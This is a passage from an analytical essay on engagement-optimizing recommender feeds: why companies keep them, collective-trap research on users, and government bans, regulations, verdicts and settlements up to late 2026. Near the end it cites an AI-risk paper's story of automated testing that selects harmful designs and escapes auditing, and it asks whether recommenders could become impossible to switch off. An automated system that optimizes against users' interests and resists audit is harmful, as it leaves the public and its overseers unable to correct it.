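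Besides losing money, companies that gave up engagement would have trouble replacing it as a measure. They have broader goals, such as keeping users happy over several years, but the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nobody has a good way to measure how one post in one feed contributes to them. Engagement provides feedback on every post almost immediately. When YouTube found that ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails, it switched in 2012 to ranking by expected watch time, which is also a measure of engagement.

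Still, companies sometimes accept less engagement. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Facebook's revenue still grew by more than a third that year. The company expected the change to protect its business in the long run. But when a filter for posts that were "bad for the world" reduced use, the company weakened it. It seems willing to lose some engagement to protect later use or avoid a scandal, but reluctant to do so for the public's benefit alone.

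Some improvements require companies to give up very little engagement. The algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, reduced polarization slightly and barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. A company may also be able to limit the spread of a harmful post without pushing it far down the feed. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cutting each user's chance of seeing a post by 10% hardly affected its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold because the post no longer passed from person to person. These numbers come from a simplified model and would differ on a real network.

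Limiting engagement optimization would thus cost a single company anywhere from almost nothing to about half its profit, depending on the change. Companies will resist the expensive changes even without competition, and for the cheaper ones they still have to consider what their rivals will do.

### Competition between platforms

TikTok showed that a feed could hold people's attention without relying much on whom they followed. Its main page shows videos from anyone, based on what the recommender predicts the user will watch. Instagram launched its own version, Reels, in 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the same year. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a broad move from feeds built on social networks to feeds built on predictions, and says TikTok's success pressured other platforms to make the same change.

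Complaints from users forced Instagram to reverse some of its changes, which slowed the spread of the new format. But the format kept growing, and by the end of 2025 Americans were spending over 30% more time watching Reels than a year earlier, according to Meta.

A simple model of two firms, with invented numbers, shows why each might keep optimizing even if both would prefer to stop. Suppose users' attention is worth $24 billion a year in advertising. If the firms behave alike, they split this revenue equally. If only one optimizes harder, it wins three-quarters, or $18 billion. The extra optimization costs $3 billion a year in engineers and computing. The table gives each firm's annual profit in billions of dollars.

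| | Firm B holds back | Firm B optimizes harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A: 12, B: 12 | A: 6, B: 15 |
| **Firm A optimizes harder** | A: 15, B: 6 | A: 9, B: 9 |

If B holds back, A earns 15 by optimizing and 12 by holding back. If B optimizes, A earns 9 by optimizing and 6 by holding back. Optimizing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Economists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both companies optimize and earn 9 each when they could have earned 12 each if both had held back.

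The model assumes that harder optimization only moves attention from one firm to the other. If it also draws people away from sleep, books or television, the firms' combined earnings grow. Once these exceed $30 billion, a quarter more than before, each firm is left with more than $12 billion even after paying the extra $3 billion. The firms would then have no reason to want a truce, and only users or the public could want one. It isn't clear whether a fixed or a growing total is closer to reality. The time that participants moved from Facebook to TikTok and YouTube in 2020 fits a fixed total, but total use has grown over the past two decades.

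Even companies that wanted to give up engagement optimization together would have trouble doing so. One could adjust its ranking weights to favor engagement again, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Competitors who agree to make their products less attractive may also break competition law. A government can solve both problems by imposing the same rule on every company and checking that they follow it.

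In August 2026, Meta agreed to something close to conditional restraint when it settled a case with American state attorneys general over harm to teenagers. It accepted a default limit of two hours a day on its apps for users under 18. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the limit drops to one hour and Meta's payments to the states rise, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). In the model's terms, the settlement reduces what Meta loses by holding back alone and requires more restraint if the others join.

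Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gave the competitive reason, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". That is plausible, but it also suits a company that would like its rivals to face the same restrictions. Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) took a harsher view in its headline, that Meta had paid to write the child-safety rules for every other platform. Both readings assume that Meta loses less by restricting teenagers' use when its competitors do the same.

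### Users who would prefer everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who keep using an app are better off with it. They studied more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 to find out whether the students used TikTok and Instagram because they liked what the apps added to their lives, or because being the only one without them was worse.

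The researchers first asked student users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They narrowed each answer to a $20 range by having students repeatedly choose between quitting for a given sum and staying. To encourage honesty, they said that a computer would set the offer for one randomly chosen student, who would receive the full offer if it was higher than their minimum. Students who overstated their minimum could therefore miss an offer they would have accepted, without any chance of raising the payment.

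For the second question, students imagined that the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to quit. For the last question, each student chose whether to leave everything as it was or have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts, and then said how much money this choice was worth to them.

| Average answer from active users | TikTok | Instagram |
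|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other students are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A user is in the trap if using the app is better than being the only one to leave, but worse than a world in which nobody uses it. The averages for TikTok imply that a typical user is $24 worse off because the app exists, and that quitting alone would leave them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79 compared with a world without TikTok. The trap doesn't require addiction or poor self-control, because a perfectly rational person would stay too. When asked why they still used the apps, users most often cited the fear of missing out.

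Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Slightly more than half of Instagram's users did not want everyone to quit, and the median user would have needed $10 to accept it. The researchers also ran the Instagram version of the test on map apps, which nobody much minds other people using. Map-app users wanted to be paid for everyone to quit, so the method does not make people appear to dislike whatever technology it tests.

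Getting everyone to leave the apps together might not free them from the trap. About 70% of users still wanted to be paid to leave when the others had been asked to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people might enjoy being among the few with access to the latest trends. Each person would then be tempted to come back after everyone had left, and they could all end up using the apps again. To stay off, people might need to agree to a binding rule.

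The study's results call for caution, partly because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The group deactivation also never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage this anywhere. They admit that their instructions came close to deception by making it sound likely. Participants in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that it had a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the app.

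TikTok fared better on a separate hypothetical question about living in a world without the app. Only 33% of its users preferred such a world, compared with 57% of Instagram's. Users evidently view a four-week break for their classmates differently from TikTok's disappearance.

The students' prices also don't measure the value of ranking, because they were for leaving the whole app. A person who changes Instagram or X to a feed of followed accounts keeps the same friends and can still receive their messages, so the fear of being left out should be much weaker. Yet most participants in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, the default. Habit and convenience may explain much of that. Ranking is also useful because people don't have time to read everything. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites Instagram's report that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in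 2016. Without ranking, the posts they missed would depend largely on when they opened the app.

TikTok differs from older platforms because the recommender is most of the product. Its users have less of a network to fall back on, and a feed without predictions would be a different service. The collective trap therefore keeps TikTok's users tied to engagement optimization itself, while on older platforms it mainly keeps them tied to a company that happens to use it.

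### Network effects and the people who depend on the feed

A service has network effects if joining becomes more worthwhile as more people join. The drop from the first to the second row of the students' answers measures this. Students needed 29% less money to leave TikTok and 21% less to leave Instagram when other students had been asked to quit. Each app kept more than two-thirds of its value to them, but the comparison covered only fellow students, and everyone else would still have been online.

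Recommenders give established platforms a related advantage in data. More users produce more records of behaviour, and better predictions may attract more users. A new platform starts without these records. It also has no data on a person who has just joined, whereas their old platform may have years of their clicks.

Companies can strengthen these effects by making life harder for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Apple's messaging app, which shows messages from Android phones in green and those from other iPhones in blue. The colours do little to improve an iPhone, but they may make teenagers embarrassed not to own one. Tying a messaging service to a social network could have a similar effect.

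Individual platforms can still fail. MySpace was the most popular social network in the United States when Facebook was still small. News Corporation paid about $580 million for its parent company in 2005 and sold MySpace six years later for about $35 million. Google, despite its money and users, closed the consumer version of its social network Google+ in 2019. Network effects can speed up a decline, since each friend who leaves gives the others less reason to stay. But MySpace's users mostly moved to Facebook, which later developed one of the most powerful ranked feeds in the world, so the technology became more widespread even though MySpace lost its position.

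Creators depend on recommendation algorithms in a different way. They can expect to reach their followers on a feed built around subscriptions, but on one built around predictions they have to find an audience afresh for each post, and success is very uneven. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites research from 2022 in which an account's most viewed video had, on average, 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok and 40 times as many on YouTube. A creator's income may depend on a few successes that the recommender made possible.

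Not all creators want to keep this system. A change in the ranking can wipe out someone's audience overnight, so creators with many loyal followers might prefer a feed that reliably showed their posts. Newcomers have more to lose, because without recommendations they would have to attract followers before anyone saw their work. Creators as a group would probably oppose a sudden switch, since their methods and contracts fit the present ranking, but some would do better afterwards.

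Small businesses depend on the advertising as much as on the feed. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that nine million of them use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. That figure doesn't show how many would fail without the tools. A chronological feed could still carry targeted ads, because choosing an ad and ordering posts are separate tasks. The harm to advertisers would probably be indirect. If people scrolled less, there would be fewer places for ads, and ad prices would rise.

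Meta's plan to combine the recommenders behind its apps and its advertising may make the two tasks harder to separate. A regulator who ordered changes to one part of a shared system might have to consider how they would affect the other. Meta would have created this difficulty through an avoidable design choice.

### Political protection

Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. That is a large sum by Washington standards, but at its 2025 rate, Meta takes in that much revenue in little more than an hour. If lobbying delayed an expensive law by even a week, it would pay for itself many times over. However, spending doesn't prove influence, and lobbyists for publishers, parents' groups and rival companies push in other directions. Large platforms also don't always want less regulation, because a rule that binds competitors can be an advantage, as the dispute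 over Meta's settlement shows.

Companies also claim that ordering posts is a form of speech. The American constitution prevents the government from choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, and platforms say that a feed expresses a similar judgment about what is worth seeing. The comparison is reasonable for rules that people have written, such as a ban on hateful posts. It is weaker for a formula that ranks posts by how likely a user seems to click on them, because nobody at the company needs to have an opinion about the result. Even a doubtful claim can delay a law for years and make it expensive to defend. This obstacle is greatest in the United States, where most of the largest platforms have their headquarters. Legislators in many other countries have more freedom to regulate feeds.

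Politicians also have reason to hesitate, because they use the feeds to reach voters, raise money and attack opponents. A party that gave them up alone would be like a student who quit TikTok while everyone else stayed. The European parties that complained about Facebook's ranking in 2019 kept posting there. But needing a platform doesn't always stop politicians from acting against it. Joe Biden's campaign joined TikTok in February 2024, and two months later he signed a law that threatened to ban the app.

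Platforms' political protection is also unstable because their owners can make enemies. If a feed seems to favour one party, the other has a motive to regulate it, and parents who worry about their children vote for both parties. Regulation does face barriers, largely delay and disagreement.

### The comparison with oil and tobacco

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) use the fossil-fuel industry as a comparison for a technology that people built and then struggle to control. They write that the industry is "presently very difficult to shut down or even regulate" because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries, and add that the same was true of tobacco for many years.

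The paper warns that a future "AI industry" might become independent of people and act much faster than oil companies do. It does not apply this warning to recommenders, but one of its stories comes close. A fictional company uses automated A/B tests to gain users, and the tests show that more people join if users cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no conclusive evidence because nobody can interpret the testing system. The story combines selection by experiment with something like the students' trap, and it needs no general intelligence.

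Giving up engagement optimization resembles giving up oil mainly in that both are collective problems. A country that stops drilling alone loses income while others continue to sell, and a platform that holds back alone loses attention in much the same way. But oil is much harder to replace. Giving it up means building power stations, vehicles and heating systems over decades, and doing it too quickly would leave people cold and hungry. A platform can switch to a different ranking with a software update. The losses would fall mostly on profits, audiences and habits, and would hardly affect anyone's supply of food or warmth.

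Tobacco is closer in these respects, since people could live without cigarettes and the industry's main defence was political and commercial. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that many people called the August agreement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment, while others doubted that it would change much. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It could owe up to about $18.6 billion under the agreement. Spread over ten years, that is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year, so the payment alone gives Meta little reason to abandon a profitable ranking system.

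The evidence of harm is much weaker than it was for tobacco. Smoking kills a large share of long-term smokers, whereas the feed experiments found small and mixed effects on attitudes, and many users benefit from recommendations. This may make public support for strict measures harder to sustain. Students also stay on TikTok partly because other students are there, whereas nicotine would keep a smoker smoking even if all their friends had quit.

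Tobacco's later history also weakens the case for calling an entrenched industry unstoppable. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11% in the early 2020s. Taxes, advertising bans, lawsuits and smoke-free buildings lowered the smoking rate while cigarettes remained legal and the companies remained profitable. The decline took more than half a century, and the industry fought most of these measures.

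## What happened when governments and courts tried to stop or change the feeds?

Governments have tried to restrain social media with lawsuits, fines and restrictions, much as they did with tobacco, but several have also cut off an entire service, sometimes overnight.

### Blocking a whole service

On 29 June 2020, India's IT ministry ordered internet providers and app stores to block 59 Chinese apps, citing national security. Two weeks earlier, 20 Indian soldiers had died in a border clash with Chinese troops. One of the blocked apps was TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other country outside China. It disappeared within days, and the government made the ban permanent in January 2021. When some people found in August 2025 that they could open TikTok's website, officials said they had not lifted the block.

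India's ban stopped TikTok's recommender there, but Indians kept watching recommended short videos on other apps. Instagram began testing Reels in India about a week after the ban, and YouTube first tested Shorts there that September. Indian companies promoted their own versions, such as Moj and Josh. Creators had to build new audiences. The companies that gained TikTok's viewers also ranked videos by predicted engagement.

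Brazil blocked X to enforce court orders. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court had told the company to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Elon Musk called this censorship and refused. X closed its Brazilian office and did not name a legal representative, so on 30 August 2024 Moraes ordered internet providers to block it. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN, which hides a user's location. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil. Bluesky reported over two million new accounts within days, most of them Brazilian, and other users moved to Meta's Threads.

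X gave in after a few weeks, suspending the accounts, naming a representative and paying about $5 million in fines. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October. The dispute changed who could post on X in Brazil but not how X ranked posts, which Moraes had never asked it to change. Some people who moved to Bluesky may have left engagement ranking for a while, because Bluesky offers a chronological feed, but Threads mainly offers a ranked one.

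Nepal's ban was much broader and ended in less than a week. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, WhatsApp and X, because they had missed a deadline to register with the communications ministry. TikTok had registered and stayed online, and many people used it or turned to VPNs. On 8 September young people protested in Kathmandu against the ban and against corruption, which had angered them for much longer. Nineteen people died that day as police fired on protesters. The government restored the platforms that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in the unrest in total.

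India blocked one service among many, for a reason that few Indian politicians opposed, while Nepal's already unpopular government blocked most of the services that people used for news, business and calls to relatives abroad. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. China has blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube since 2009 while Chinese companies provide their own feeds, which suggests that substitutes matter a good deal. In India and China, the two countries where a ban has lasted, people have kept using recommenders from other companies.

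### A forced sale

In April 2024, President Joe Biden signed a law giving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying the app. Congress feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched, so the law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, relying mainly on the risk to users' data.

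TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January. It returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year. In the days before the shutdown, hundreds of thousands of Americans had joined RedNote, another Chinese app with its own recommender.

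The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit. ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture, which agreed to retrain it on American users' data and keep it on Oracle's servers.

The recommender therefore stayed in use under new supervision. Retraining it on American viewers' data may change which videos people see, but its purpose is still to predict what they will watch. Some members of Congress asked whether the licence amounted to the cooperation that their law had forbidden. Within days of the handover, some users complained that the app was suppressing posts critical of Trump, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily check because TikTok, unlike X, has not published its code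 and weights.

### Rules on the ranking

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain the main factors in their ranking. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms that break these rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

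Platforms added these options but kept the profiled feed as the default. TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular in the user's region and around the world, so the selection still depends on engagement, but other people's rather than the user's own. Meta offered a chronological feed. Few people are likely to choose either version if they have to look for it. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the option and returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made the option hard to find. It ordered the company to make the choice easy to find and to keep it in place for Dutch users, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it didn't comply.

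The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has also acted on addictive design. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users for watching videos, and by August TikTok had agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. The case about the main app has taken much longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and two years later issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok would need to change the basic design of the service. A preliminary finding does not oblige a company to change anything, and TikTok could contest it or offer commitments before a final decision.

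China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, go further on paper. Companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and see or delete the labels the software has assigned them. They may not design algorithms that induce addiction. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", so they give the government influence over speech as well as protecting users.

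Large Chinese apps added the switches, but the feeds remained. In November 2024 the regulator began another campaign, telling companies to deal with addiction and "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing people more of the same. This suggests that the 2022 rules had not solved these problems. The rules had evidently not stopped companies from building more powerful systems either, since Kuaishou deployed its generative recommender, OneRec, in 2025.

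A 2024 California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors a personalized feed, which it calls an "addictive feed", without a parent's consent. Meta, Google and TikTok argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects choosing posts as an editorial judgment. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to block the law. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he likened feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and contrasted them with the moral judgments in the companies' content rules. Field (2026) reports in *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* that he refused again on 21 August.

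Davila's comparison of a recommender to a mirror is a poor one, since people at the company choose the weights and X's algorithm seems to have changed whom its users followed. But a feed can influence people without expressing anyone's opinion, so he could still be right that the feed isn't the company's speech.

The companies pressed an appeals court in September to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). Meanwhile, the state adopted a stricter law, AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. It bars addictive feeds and autoplay for children under 16 even if their parents consent, but lets the children keep their accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026), an addictive feed is one that selects or prioritizes users' posts using information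 associated with the user or their device. On a plain reading, a platform could still show every child the same most-liked videos. The law would then end personalization but not engagement ranking, much like TikTok's alternative feed in Europe.

Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyers accused California of trying to "appoint the State as the editor, curator and controller of online speech". TikTok gave the example of a mother who has checked the app, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that recommendations about music and science are good for her daughter, but cannot allow them under the new law. On 3 December the state's lawyers refused to postpone enforcement and argued that the companies had waited too long to sue, according to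 Atkins's *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (2026).

Both California laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the appeal on SB 976 is likely to be argued in the spring. Nobody knows yet whether children in California will spend less time on a feed that isn't personalized, or find a personalized one elsewhere.

### Australia's minimum age

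Australia restricted who could have an account rather than changing the feeds. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or parents. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Mint's *Australias highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. An earlier report, Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* (2026), gives the maximum as A$54.6 million.

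The platforms removed, deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-January, and Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* reports another 310,000 by early March. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably idle.

Surveys by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, give a better idea of what children did. The share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% just before the law to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). But 81.5% had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks, compared with almost 86% before the law. The share who used social media at least daily fell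 from about 60% to 58%, according to *Αυστραλία*, a report by the Greek news site enikos.gr. The follow-up survey covered 803 children, so the small declines in use could be partly due to chance, but the decline in accounts is harder to explain that way.

Use fell less than account-holding, partly because children can watch many videos without an account. Not having an account may still affect what the algorithm recommends, because a platform usually has less data about a viewer who has not logged in. Children who kept an account under a false age may lose protections meant for teenagers, because the software could treat them as adults.

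About half of the children who kept accounts told the regulator that the platform had never checked their age. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that some platforms also asked users who had already said they were under 16 to take another age check, which let some back in. These failures are better evidence of how hard the companies tried than of what children would do under a strict ban. The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but had fined none of them by the end of March.

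Children also moved to other services. The survey found that they made more use of messaging apps and online games, which the law mostly exempts, and downloads of smaller apps such as RedNote, Yope and Lemon8 reportedly jumped. More than 65% of the children said the ban had made no difference to their lives.

A study in the *British Medical Journal* found that 85% of a group of young Australians were still using restricted platforms six months after the law began. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives their ages as 12 to 15, but the Associated Press gives 12 to 17. If the group included 16- and 17-year-olds, who may legally have accounts, the figure is weaker evidence of evasion.

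The government said in June that it was considering a stronger law. Outlook India reported that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compared the ban to the introduction of compulsory seat belts in the 1970s, which also met objections. In November 2026 the High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. Both argue that the law restricts political communication.

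### Verdicts, an order and a settlement

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. People who say social media harmed them have therefore sued over the apps' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley G.M., who started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. If Meta also pays 70% of the punitive damages, its share of the total equals about 11 minutes of its revenue. The jury ordered no changes to the apps.

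The verdict matters more as a guide to other cases. Kaley was the first of nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in a consolidated action. If each won $6 million, the companies would owe about $15 billion, although later juries may well award less or nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that a federal appeals court in August let some 2,400 suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 blocks them.

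A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta misled young people about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told the jury to count people under 18 who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The penalty was for deception, so the jury did not have to find that the apps had made 75,000 children ill.

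Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the rest of the case without a jury. His 6 August ruling, New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), holds that Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares, such as clean air. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls. He ordered it to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage over five years, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed 15 years, but Biedscheid thought that went beyond the existing harm. He also reduced the amount because other companies shared the blame.

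Competition discourages companies from restraining themselves, and it also discouraged the judge from restraining Meta. He would not order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, though he found that they contributed to the harm. He reasoned that legislators or the executive should deal with features the whole industry uses. Changing them only at Meta could unreasonably harm its ability to compete, and might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. He rejected the state's strictest proposals on age checks partly because they would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms".

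A New Mexico judge barred Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 in the state to an adult, which changes the software that suggests accounts. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge felt unable to order changes to Meta's algorithm, but that is true only of the feed. The evidence for the order included an internal test in 2019, in which Meta found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse them, were teenagers. A Meta employee also wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the company's rules.

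Most of Biedscheid's other measures were Meta's own proposals. The order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. The measures cover only New Mexico. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. The company said it would appeal. If it posts a bond, the five years will not run during the appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to last months or even years.

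On 18 August another trial opened in Oakland, California, with four states representing the 29 that had sued Meta in 2023. It ended after eight days with the settlement that limits teenagers' daily use by default and requires Meta to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, so the jury never decided whether Meta's design had harmed children. Most states joined the settlement, but New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts", according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. The deal still needed a judge's approval when it was announced.

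The settlement affects the feed more than the verdicts do. NPR reports that Meta must block teenagers' use between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block, and must admit an independent auditor. It must also offer teenagers a feed that is not personalized, which parents can make the default. That option could matter a good deal, since Europe's experience suggests that users seldom look for an alternative on their own. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and together paying a matching sum, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Neither company had joined by early November.

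### Weak science and protected speech

Critics of the verdicts doubt that social media has caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a research review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Biedscheid himself cited the report's list of other proposed causes, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. Much of his evidence consisted of trends, such as a 16% rise in persistent sadness among New Mexico's high-school students between 2013 and 2023, a period when many things besides Instagram changed.

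The objection is strong against the nuisance ruling, which depends on a claim about the state's young people as a group. It is weaker against the Los Angeles verdict, because an app can seriously harm one heavy user even if its average effect is close to zero. Jurors had to decide only whether the design had more likely than not contributed substantially to Kaley's illness. But that meant judging what her life would have been like without the apps, which no experiment could establish. The New Mexico jury's penalty and the ban on recommending children to adult strangers hardly depend on the disputed research.

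According to the objection about speech, infinite scroll is harmless if the posts are dull. If people scroll because of what they see, a lawsuit over the scrolling is partly a lawsuit over the posts, most of which are lawful. A company that fears such suits may remove anything that could upset a teenager, including posts by people recovering from an eating disorder who want to help others. Biedscheid tried to avoid this by preferring measures that leave the posts alone, such as default settings and limits on notifications. This made his order safer for speech but limited its effect on the feed.

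American courts have not settled whether ranking is speech. Davila decided on 5 August that personalized feeds were not the companies' expression. The next day, Biedscheid declined to order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because he feared violating the First Amendment. The companies describe the feed as other people's content when they invoke Section 230, but as their own editorial judgment when they invoke the First Amendment. According to Mondaq, lawyers had expected a platform that lost one protection to gain the other. Davila's ruling could leave a recommender with neither. If higher courts agree with him, American legislators will have much more freedom to regulate ranking than they seemed to have before 2026.

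### Results by type of measure

The table groups the measures by what they act on. Fines and time limits can leave the ranking unchanged, so the New Mexico order and the Meta settlement each appear more than once.

| Measure | What happened to the recommender | Where users went | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping a service** | | | |
| India, TikTok, 2020 | Stopped in India | Instagram, YouTube and Indian apps | Permanent since 2021; officials denied lifting it in August 2025 |
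| Brazil, X, 2024 | Stopped, then returned with no required change to ranking | Bluesky and Threads | Just over five weeks |
| Nepal, 26 platforms, 2025 | Stopped, then returned with no required change to ranking | TikTok, or the same services through VPNs | Four days |
| **Changing its ranking** | | | |
| EU Digital Services Act, from 2023 | Kept profiling as the default and gained an alternative | No known large move | In force; preliminary finding on TikTok's design in February 2026 |
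| China's rules, from 2022 | Kept running, with a switch for personalization | No known large move | Regulator began a further campaign in November 2024 |
| California's SB 976 and AB 1709 | Personalized feeds for minors need parental consent; none allowed under 16 | Too early to know | Due on 1 January 2027; companies are challenging both |
| New Mexico order, 2026 | Must stop suggesting minors' accounts to adults; feed ranking unchanged | Too early to know | Five years, subject to appeal |
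| Meta settlement, 2026 | Must offer teenagers a feed without personalization | Too early to know | Needed court approval when announced |
| **Restricting its users** | | | |
| Australia's minimum age, from 2025 | Unchanged for account holders aged 16 and over | Most children stayed; some used messaging, games and smaller apps more | In force; High Court heard challenges in November 2026 |
| Meta settlement, 2026 | Available to teenagers for two hours a day by default | Too early to know | Needed court approval when announced |
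| **Penalizing or replacing its owner** | | | |
| US TikTok law, 2024 | Licensed to a new venture, which agreed to retrain it | Some joined RedNote before the deadline | Half-day shutdown; sale closed in January 2026 |
| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 | No change ordered | No known move | One award of $6 million; thousands of similar claims remain |
| New Mexico penalty and repair fund, 2026 | No change from the payments themselves | No known move | $942 million in all; Meta said it would appeal the August order |
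| Meta settlement, 2026 | No change from the payments themselves | No known move | Up to about $17 billion over ten years |

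## If the feeds were switched off, would their effects disappear?

No government has yet managed to stop every recommender at once and leave users no rival service to join. Even if one did, recommenders could still be prepotent, because the definition covers both the technology and the transformation it causes. Switching off the feeds would come too late if they had already changed people or institutions in ways nobody could undo.

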